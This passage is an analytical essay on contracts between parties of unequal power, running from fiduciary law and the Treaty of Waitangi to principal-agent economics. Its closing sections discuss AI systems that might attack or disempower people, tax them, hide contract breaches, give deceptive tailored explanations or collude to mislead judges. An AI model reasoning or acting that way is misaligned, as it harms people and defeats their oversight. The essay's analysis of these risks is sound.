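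A fiduciary may have to give up a profit even after acting honestly. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a trust's solicitor used information he had gained through his work to buy shares in a company the trust already partly owned. The shares rose, and the trust made money too. He still had to hand over his profit, though he was allowed generous pay for his work. Outsiders can check whether a fiduciary made money on the side more easily than whether the fiduciary gave good advice. The rule, though it seems harsh, therefore helps most when the weaker party can't judge the quality of the work.

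A fiduciary duty protects the weaker party without requiring them to understand every decision, because the expert must decide for their benefit. Independent advice is meant to give them enough understanding to decide for themselves. Unconscionability protects them from the worst results even if they never understand the deal.

Advice can easily become a formality. In *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022), an unemployed Australian borrowed against his houses at high interest with no realistic way to pay. The lenders' solicitor had required certificates stating that the borrower had received independent legal and financial advice. The High Court still ruled for the borrower, because the solicitor knew enough to see that he was likely to lose his property and had deliberately avoided asking more questions. The Canadian judges in Heller's case add that even good advice may do nothing for someone who is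 desperate. Advice would not have got the medic's refugee out from under the collapsing shelter.

### Deals that people want

Critics object that protecting people can prevent them from making deals they want. If courts cancel elderly parents' guarantees, banks may stop accepting them, and parents who understand the risk would be unable to help their children. Justice Côté made a related point when she called the liberty to bind oneself by agreement one of the most important that a free people has.

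Lenders lose money when courts cancel guarantees, but the loss may be small if they can protect themselves cheaply. Suppose a bank makes 100 loans of 50,000, each guaranteed by the borrower's parents. Ten borrowers default, and courts cancel two of the guarantees. The bank loses 100,000, an average of 1,000 per loan. If it had paid a solicitor 400 to advise each set of parents, it would have spent 40,000 and could have relied on nearly all the guarantees. Parents who still wanted to sign after getting advice could have done so.

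Courts can also uphold a deal but set a fair price. In *The Medina* (1876), about 550 pilgrims were stranded on a rock in the Red Sea, and a passing captain demanded £4,000 to take them to Jeddah. The court refused to enforce that price but awarded £1,800, so captains still had a reason to stop. English law similarly makes people who lack capacity pay a reasonable price for necessities, so a shop can sell them food without worrying that it will have no right to payment.

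The objection is hardest to answer when someone wants the harsh deal itself. The Australian borrower wanted his loan, and people like him may now find it harder to borrow. Some of them would have sold a house in time and come out ahead. Heller's case is easier, because he wanted to deliver food and got to keep doing it. He had never weighed the $14,500 fee, so removing it didn't take away a bargain he had chosen.

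### Two texts of one treaty

Treaties between European empires and indigenous peoples are historical evidence of how open-ended agreements turn out when the parties don't understand them equally well. Many had no end date, left the stronger side's powers vague, and were written to bind descendants.

On 6 February 1840, at Waitangi in northern New Zealand, Captain William Hobson signed a treaty with Māori chiefs, or rangatira, on behalf of Queen Victoria. The British had drafted it in English, and the missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated it into Māori. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed, nearly all of them on the Māori text, te Tiriti o Waitangi. The Waitangi Tribunal's *English text* reproduces both versions, along with a modern translation of the Māori one by Sir Hugh Kawharu, a former member of the Tribunal:

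| | English text | Māori text, as Kawharu translates it |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs give | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | "the complete government" over their land, for ever |
| What they keep | Possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" over their lands, villages and treasures |
| What they say about their own understanding | They have "been made fully to understand" the treaty | They have "seen the shape of these words" |

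In the Māori text, the chiefs gave *kawanatanga*, or governorship, a word that comes from *kawana*, a Māori version of "governor". NZHistory explains that "sovereignty" had no direct translation, since no central ruler governed the country, and that Māori knew *kawanatanga* from the Bible and *kawana* from the governor of New South Wales. The chiefs kept *tino rangatiratanga*, their full authority as chiefs. A person reading only the Māori text could reasonably think that they had kept more power than they gave away.

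The chiefs lacked familiarity with British language and legal concepts, not intelligence. They had traded with Europeans for decades, and in 1835 northern chiefs had declared that only they could make law in their territories. On 5 February they questioned Hobson's proposal at length. The British had a similar difficulty with Māori concepts, and few of their officials could have explained what *rangatiratanga* involved. But the British had drafted the treaty and provided the translator, and they had an empire behind them when the two sides later disagreed about what the treaty meant.

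### What the chiefs agreed to

William Colenso, a missionary printer who took notes at Waitangi, interrupted just before the signing to ask Hobson whether the chiefs understood the treaty. Hobson replied that he had done all he could to make them understand it. By Dougherty's standard, taking all reasonable steps wouldn't be enough if the chiefs were still badly mistaken about the main thing they were giving up.

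New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate Māori claims against the Crown. *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) summarises the Tribunal's finding that Hobson and his agents meant to acquire sovereignty but presented the treaty as a way to control British settlers and protect Māori. The Tribunal found that the northern chiefs who signed that month had asked for and received assurances that the governor would be their equal, and had agreed to share power on that basis. They left the details to be negotiated later, case by case, wherever the two populations mixed.

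The Tribunal reasoned that because Britain drafted and explained the treaty, it had to make its intentions absolutely clear. This resembles reading a contract against its author, but goes further because the Tribunal considered what people said aloud as well as the written text. It also resembles Millum and Bromwich's needle case, in which a person permits only what both sides understood the request to cover.

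Hobson's Pledge, a campaign group, disagrees. It relies on Colenso's record of the speeches, in which several chiefs objected to having a governor, and on speeches at a conference in 1860. Colenso's record is good evidence that the chiefs saw the danger of being placed below a governor. But if they raised that fear and then signed after hearing that he would be their equal, the speeches support the Tribunal's reading at least as well. The 1860 speeches came after twenty years of British government, so they are weaker evidence of what anyone thought in 1840.

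The Tribunal had said in earlier reports that Māori ceded sovereignty, as the NZ Herald points out. Its later finding doesn't mean that the Crown lacks sovereignty today, and the Tribunal expressly left open how the Crown acquired it. The government also doesn't have to act on the Tribunal's findings.

### Reading treaties as the signatories understood them

American judges developed a rule for similar problems. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the US Supreme Court held that courts must read a treaty's words "in the sense in which they would naturally be understood by the Indians".

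The rule can decide a case. In the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish "in common with" the settlers. The government had negotiated in Chinook Jargon, a trade language with a small vocabulary that many of those present didn't speak. The state later argued that the treaties gave tribal members only the same chance to fish as anyone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the treaties entitled the tribes to a share of the catch, up to half, because the government's negotiators had assured them that they could go on living by fishing. Congress can still override a treaty if it makes that intention clear.

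Canadian courts also resolve doubtful words in favour of the indigenous party, but they look for the reading that best reconciles what both sides wanted at the time. In 1850 the Anishinaabe gave up a vast area north of lakes Huron and Superior for a yearly payment. The Crown promised to raise the payment if the land produced enough. It could rise to $4 a person, or higher if the Queen was "graciously pleased" to order it. The payment reached $4 in 1875 and stayed there. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown had to consider increases diligently and honourably, and that it had broken the treaty by failing to do so.

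### New Zealand in 2026

New Zealand's courts enforce the Treaty mainly where Parliament has written it into a law, so the protection it gives depends largely on that law's wording. Some laws require officials to "give effect to" the Treaty's principles, while others require them only to "take into account" those principles, which leaves officials free to decide against them. Te Ao Māori News' *Government set to reduce Treaty in legislation to lowest possible standard* (2026) reported that ministers had agreed to make "take into account" the strongest wording allowed, in changes affecting 23 laws.

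At the end of July, the Tribunal found that the government had already breached the Treaty by planning the reforms without consulting Māori. It called the reforms "a significant constitutional regression" and recommended an immediate pause. Ministers refused, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review* (2026).

The government introduced three bills in September. One would repeal references to Treaty principles in several laws, another would standardise descriptive references, and the third would replace various duties with "take into account". Te Ao Māori News' *Te Pāti Māori condemns the Government’s three Treaty bills* (2026) reported that the justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, denied that the bills would weaken the Treaty and said they would make the law consistent. But a law that changes from "give effect to" to "take into account" requires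 less of officials, even if it is consistent. All three bills passed their first votes and went to a committee.

The election on 7 November left their future undecided. The three governing parties won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, and are running a caretaker government, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). Two of them, ACT and New Zealand First, want to abolish the Tribunal, though ACT would first let it finish the older historical claims. But the government needs the support of a new party, Opportunity, which campaigned for giving the Treaty more weight in lawmaking, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (2026). As of 1 December, the parties had not formed a government.

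### What the islanders could use

A Canadian court would probably find that the islanders couldn't protect their interests, because they need water and only the company understands what its terms will mean in practice. The court could then remove the clause in which they give up all their claims, but keep a fair price for water. An Australian court would ask what the company knew, and the company would struggle to claim it was unaware of the problem, because nobody else understands its machines.

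Independent advice would help the islanders less than it would have helped the Amadios. A lawyer from the mainland could explain the contract's four sentences in ten minutes, but not how the machines might fail. Selling water does not by itself give the company a fiduciary duty. The company could agree to put the islanders' interests first when it chooses a method, but it couldn't sensibly promise the same when it sets its prices.

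The islanders can avoid one of the problems at Waitangi, where later readers have had to rely heavily on the notes of one missionary:

> Before anyone signs, the company will explain this contract at a public meeting, and the islanders will keep a recording. If the explanation differs from the written words, the islanders may rely on whichever is better for them.

The company's lawyers would then have a good reason to check what its engineers planned to tell the meeting.

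## Who is in control when one party is far more capable?

A recording of the public meeting would show what the company told the islanders, but not what should happen when a pump fails in a way nobody discussed. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation that may arise. Almost every long contract is incomplete, so someone has to decide whatever it leaves open. The right to make those decisions is called residual control.

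Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and Hart and John Moore (1990), treated the owner of an asset as the party with residual control, which is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If a contract for hiring a van doesn't mention advertising, the van's owner decides whether the hirer may paint a slogan on it. This matters because people are less willing to invest in something that another person controls.

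Suppose the island has a fish cannery that could run on waste heat from the power plant. The pipes would cost 30,000 and save 50,000. The contract doesn't mention waste heat, so the plant's owner controls it. If the company owns the plant, it can wait until the cannery has laid the pipes, then threaten to shut the valve unless the cannery shares the savings. If they split the 50,000 evenly, the cannery loses 5,000 overall. A cannery that foresees this won't lay the pipes. It would lay them if it owned the plant, but the company might then hold back improvements of its own for the same reason. Grossman, Hart and Moore would therefore give ownership to the side whose investment matters more.

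On this reasoning, the islanders might be better off owning the plant. But in these models, both sides usually understand a new situation once it arises, even though they couldn't write it into the contract beforehand. If the islanders owned the plant but only the company understood it, they would have the right to decide but wouldn't know what to choose.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

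*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over some of a company's biggest decisions, for example, but often approve whatever the directors propose.

In the model, a principal with formal authority relies on an agent for advice. Suppose the islanders have the final say over how to treat their water, and the company advises them. There are at least three methods, which all look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be disastrous. The islanders find their best option with probability E, and the company finds its own favourite with probability e.

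If the islanders know what is best for them, they choose it, whatever the company recommends. If only the company knows, it recommends its own favourite and the islanders agree, because that is better than guessing or doing nothing. With E = 0.05 and e = 0.95, the results are:

| Who knows | How often | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The islanders, with or without the company | 5% | The islanders choose their best option |
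| Only the company | 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90% | The islanders approve the company's favourite |
| Nobody | 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5% | Nothing changes |

The company therefore decides in practice in (1−E)e of cases, or 90%, although the islanders could overrule it every time.

This may not hurt the islanders if both sides want the same thing. If a is the probability that the company's favourite is also best for the islanders, they get their best option in E+(1−E)ea of cases, which is about 86% when a is 0.9 and 50% when a is 0.5. Without the company they would get it in only 5% of cases, so they are much better off with an adviser even if it shares their interests only half the time.

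Having the final say helps the islanders little, because it matters only when both sides know the answer, which happens in just under 5% of cases. If the islanders gave the company the right to decide and both sides kept investigating just as hard, the islanders' chance of getting their best option would fall from 86.2% to 85.8% if a is 0.9, and from 50.1% to 47.8% if a is 0.5. Hiring an engineer would help them much more. If that raised E to 0.5, they would get their best option in 74% of cases even with a at 0.5. The law instead tries to raise a, by requiring good faith or, in closer relationships, a fiduciary's loyalty.

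In Aghion and Tirole's model, each side also chooses how hard to investigate. The islanders have less reason to check a capable adviser who shares their aims, so checking less is sensible unless they have misjudged those aims. The company puts in less effort if it expects the islanders to overrule it.

The company may also keep quiet. If it had the final say, it would always gain by helping the islanders investigate, since they might find a good option it had missed. When the islanders have the final say, helping them makes them more likely to overrule the company. The company then gains from helping only if the islanders' favourite option would give it, on average, more than a share e (here 95%) of what it would get from its own favourite. The islanders could therefore end up knowing less if they keep the right to decide.

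These results assume that nobody can describe the options in the contract, that each side learns everything or nothing, and that bonuses don't change what the company recommends. They also assume that the islanders know how closely the company's interests match theirs, which real customers often don't. The number a is the average share of the islanders' best result that they get from the company's favourite method. It can be read as a probability only when just two methods are worth considering and the islanders get the full benefit from one and nothing from the other.

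The most important assumption is that the company's preferred option is never worse for the islanders than doing nothing. Without it, approving whatever the company recommends could be reckless. Aghion and Tirole suggest a safeguard for one case where the assumption fails. The principal refuses to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful option. But this works only if the principal can verify the evidence, and the islanders may not be able to.

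### When the better-informed party gains by silence

The islanders in this model know what they need to find out, but people often don't, because a danger has never occurred to them. Economists call this unawareness. It is harder to deal with than ordinary uncertainty, since people can't ask about a danger they have never thought of or demand a lower price because of it.

*Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) models an insurer who can foresee more than the customer. The insurer can mention an event the customer has overlooked, which makes the customer aware of it, or leave it out of the contract. In some of the model's equilibria, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the insurer deliberately offers an incomplete contract.

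A supplier can sometimes profit by telling customers about a danger, because they may then buy protection against it. Suppose a homeowner has thought about fire but not about floods, and covering her against floods would cost an insurer 2,000 a year on average. If she would pay 2,600 for flood cover once she knew about the danger, the insurer gains 600 by mentioning it. But if she would think floods unlikely and pay only 650, the insurer does better to say nothing and sell her a policy that covers only fire. A supplier also gains by staying silent if the truth would make customers leave or ask for an expensive guarantee.

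Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden and Xiaojian Zhao found a similar trade-off in employment in *Incentives for Unawareness* (2012). A worker who doesn't realise there is another way to do the job carries on as usual. An employer who points out the alternatives may get better work, but must then pay the worker enough to choose the one the employer prefers. The employer profits more by staying silent when the usual way is good enough and changing the worker's incentives would be expensive.

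Unawareness can also lead people to give up control. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Zhao found that a less aware investor tends to let an expert choose from a larger set of projects, which gives the expert more reason to keep the investor unaware. Islanders who can't think of anything that might go wrong with a new method may likewise see no harm in letting the company use any method it likes.

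Competition helps in Filiz-Ozbay's model when the insurers are equally aware of the risks. A rival can win the homeowner's business by pointing out that her policy doesn't cover floods. But a rival whose own policy has the same gap may keep quiet, and there is no rival on the island.

Customers can protect themselves a little by drawing inferences from the offer itself. In *Contractual traps*, a party who lacks the full picture can use the contract to infer some of what it doesn't know and judge whether the offer is reasonable. It can also look for evidence before signing. The islanders might ask why a company that calls its water perfectly safe wants them to give up claims for unknown harm. The clause gives them a reason to investigate, even though it doesn't identify the harm.

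### Who holds the stronger party to its word?

Even if the islanders knew everything and had every right they could want, the contract would fail if nobody could make the company honour it. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered two people without a government who agree that one will perform now and the other later. The one who goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words alone are too weak to restrain greed and ambition. Hobbes thought such an agreement lapses as soon as either has good reason to suspect the other. A contract is reliable only if some power over both parties can force them to perform.

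A customer can deal with a much richer bank because the court is stronger than both of them. The court doesn't help against someone stronger than itself, such as Hobbes's sovereign. In Hobbes's account, subjects agree with one another to obey the sovereign, who makes no contract with them and therefore can't break one.

Hobbes also thought that no individual is strong enough to feel safe alone, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of others. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who live among us but pose no such threat. They are so much weaker than us in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment, whatever we do to them. Hume thought that common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could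 own nothing against our will. In his view, people keep rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and we would gain nothing by keeping such rules with these creatures.

This is plausible as a prediction about how the strong behave, but less convincing as an account of what they owe. Someone who steals an orphaned baby's inheritance wrongs the baby, even if nobody ever finds out or takes revenge. Hume's next example also shows the danger of letting the strong decide who is too weak to matter. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over native Americans had tempted the Europeans to see themselves in this position and to abandon justice and even humanity.

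### Trading with a more capable machine

People are the stronger party in Hume's example, but they may be the weaker one when dealing with advanced AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, or somewhat more so, and that plan strategically for goals we don't share. The law treats such a system as its owner's property, so the owner may delete it and nobody has to keep a promise made to it.

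Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and AIs each choose either to attack, trying to disable the other side permanently, or to leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

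A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the treaty. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injury. The two sides could then make small trades that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking.

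That calculation assumes a distant trade is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that isn't always true. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, perhaps because the relationship might end at any time, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than a successful attack is worth. In this model, trade can outweigh a successful attack only if the loss of value per trade is below 0.06%, which is more plausible if the two sides trade many times a day.

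The argument also requires that neither side knows when trading will end. As a known last trade approached, each side would have less to lose by attacking and more reason to strike first. The lack of an end date makes the islanders' contract more dangerous for them, but here it helps keep the peace. Even without an end date, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people are still clearly stronger and must give something up to do so, to show that people mean to cooperate.

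Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that is better than people at everything could still have reason to trade with them. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She is faster than her accountant, but she saves money by paying the accountant $300 because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI might similarly leave less valuable work to people.

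This shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that people would earn enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the resources needed to keep people alive might be worth more to an AI than the people are, for example if people and the AI needed the same scarce energy. They also accept that their proposal wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no effort or loss. An AI might use its contract rights to become that powerful. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would base penalties on how much power an AI gained, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

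### Trading, taxing and taking

An AI that is too strong to punish might still have reasons for restraint. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. What it does depends on what people can do in response:

| People's position | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| They can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than the theft | It trades |
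| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI | It takes some of the zinc, but not enough to drive them away |
| They can't punish it or leave | It taxes them, leaving enough for them to keep producing |
| They can't punish it or leave, and it has only one chance to take the zinc, but they haven't produced it yet | It pays in advance |

These results require the AI to be patient, except where people can punish it. Suppose it could seize everything and get 100 units of zinc this year, but people would then produce so little that it got only 20 in each later year. If it taxed them instead, it would get 60 every year. An AI that valued next year's zinc at 90% of this year's would prefer the tax, which would be worth 600 to it in total, compared with 280 for seizing everything. One that valued next year's zinc at less than half of this year's would seize everything. Thompson concludes that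 the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither credibly punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is also impatient. He thinks a machine that could last indefinitely would probably be patient.

Even so, patience alone does not make the AI keep a promise. In the third case, it takes what it wants every year and gives nothing back. Thompson suggests it might commit to a fixed tax rate, as some rulers have done, to encourage people to produce more, but people would need a reason to believe the commitment.

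The fourth case is more hopeful, because it ends in real trade. People produce only enough to live on until the AI pays them, so there is nothing worth stealing. This works only if the AI can't force them to produce more. Thompson argues that a patient AI would at least keep its slaves healthy and productive. That would protect people from pointless cruelty, but it would hardly leave them free to bargain.

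Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic about trade than Thompson, partly because an attack in their model ends the relationship. Thompson's AI can instead take a share of what people produce year after year, and it gains more this way than by trading with them. If Salib and Goldstein added that option to their model, peaceful trade might break down unless people could still impose losses on an AI that took from them. Their case for AI rights is therefore strongest while people and their courts still have real power.

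### When nobody can follow the evidence

Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, argues that the objective standard of assent already allows for contracts with machines that may not understand anything. He compares this standard to the Turing test, in which a questioner judges a machine by its typed answers alone. A court that looks only at words and conduct wouldn't need to know what, if anything, the machine was thinking. On this view, a machine that understood nothing could make a binding contract with a person who hadn't understood the terms either.

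Courts use the objective standard to decide whether someone has agreed, but lawmakers must still decide whether an AI can be a party at all. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks they could make AIs legal persons but shouldn't do so now. If they did, a carmaker might say that its self-driving car must pay for a crash, and the victim couldn't collect anything from a car that owned nothing. The AIs that Salib and Goldstein describe would own property, which partly answers this objection, but a court would still have to find the property and be able to take it.

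The court would also have to work out whether the AI had broken the contract. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will never fully understand some of an advanced AI's decisions. Suppose an AI refuses a loan based on 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the result. An explanation that lists all 100 and how the AI weighed them may be too complicated to help anyone. Yampolskiy adds that a capable AI could tailor a false explanation to what a particular listener would believe.

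Yampolskiy's argument is about completely accurate explanations, but people usually need less than that. They can also sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it. In his own example, a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that it can force checkmate in 12 moves. But many promised results are harder to check, such as a vaccine's effects in thirty years, and people may not know which tests to run.

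The most serious objection to relying on contracts with a much more capable party is that the other side may be unable either to understand the contract or to enforce it. Often one ability makes up for the lack of the other. Customers who can't follow their contract can still rely on a court, and traders without a court can stop buying when they notice bad goods. But a party far more capable than both its customers and the judges may be able to hide a breach and also resist the penalty.

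Suppose a party can gain 100 by breaking a contract. If a court would detect the breach 90% of the time and collect the penalty in 90% of those cases, the party would pay 81% of the time, so a penalty of about 123 would deter it. If both figures fell to 10%, the party would pay only 1% of the time, and the penalty would have to be 10,000. A court that can rarely collect small penalties is unlikely to collect one that large.

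This also weakens the arguments for peaceful trade. In Salib and Goldstein's model, both sides can tell what they have received. If an AI could supply a vaccine with a hidden defect, the buyer might count the trade as a success and keep buying. Likewise, the people Thompson describes can respond to a theft only if they notice it.

Courts could use other AIs to examine the evidence. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts and help write, interpret and enforce the law. But a judge who can't assess an AI's advice is in the same position as the islanders in Aghion and Tirole's model, with the right to decide but little real control. Advice from several AIs might help if they had different interests and could expose one another's mistakes, but if they shared interests or colluded, their agreement might falsely reassure the judge.

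The islanders are better placed for now, because their company is still weaker than a mainland court. The judge may not understand the machines, but can order an independent water test and seize the company's money if the water fails it. Over time, the court's power could weaken even if the company never became cleverer. Once the old wells had failed, shutting the company down would leave the islanders without water, which could hurt them more than the breach. The company could then ignore a threat to close it, because the islanders would beg the judge not to carry it out.
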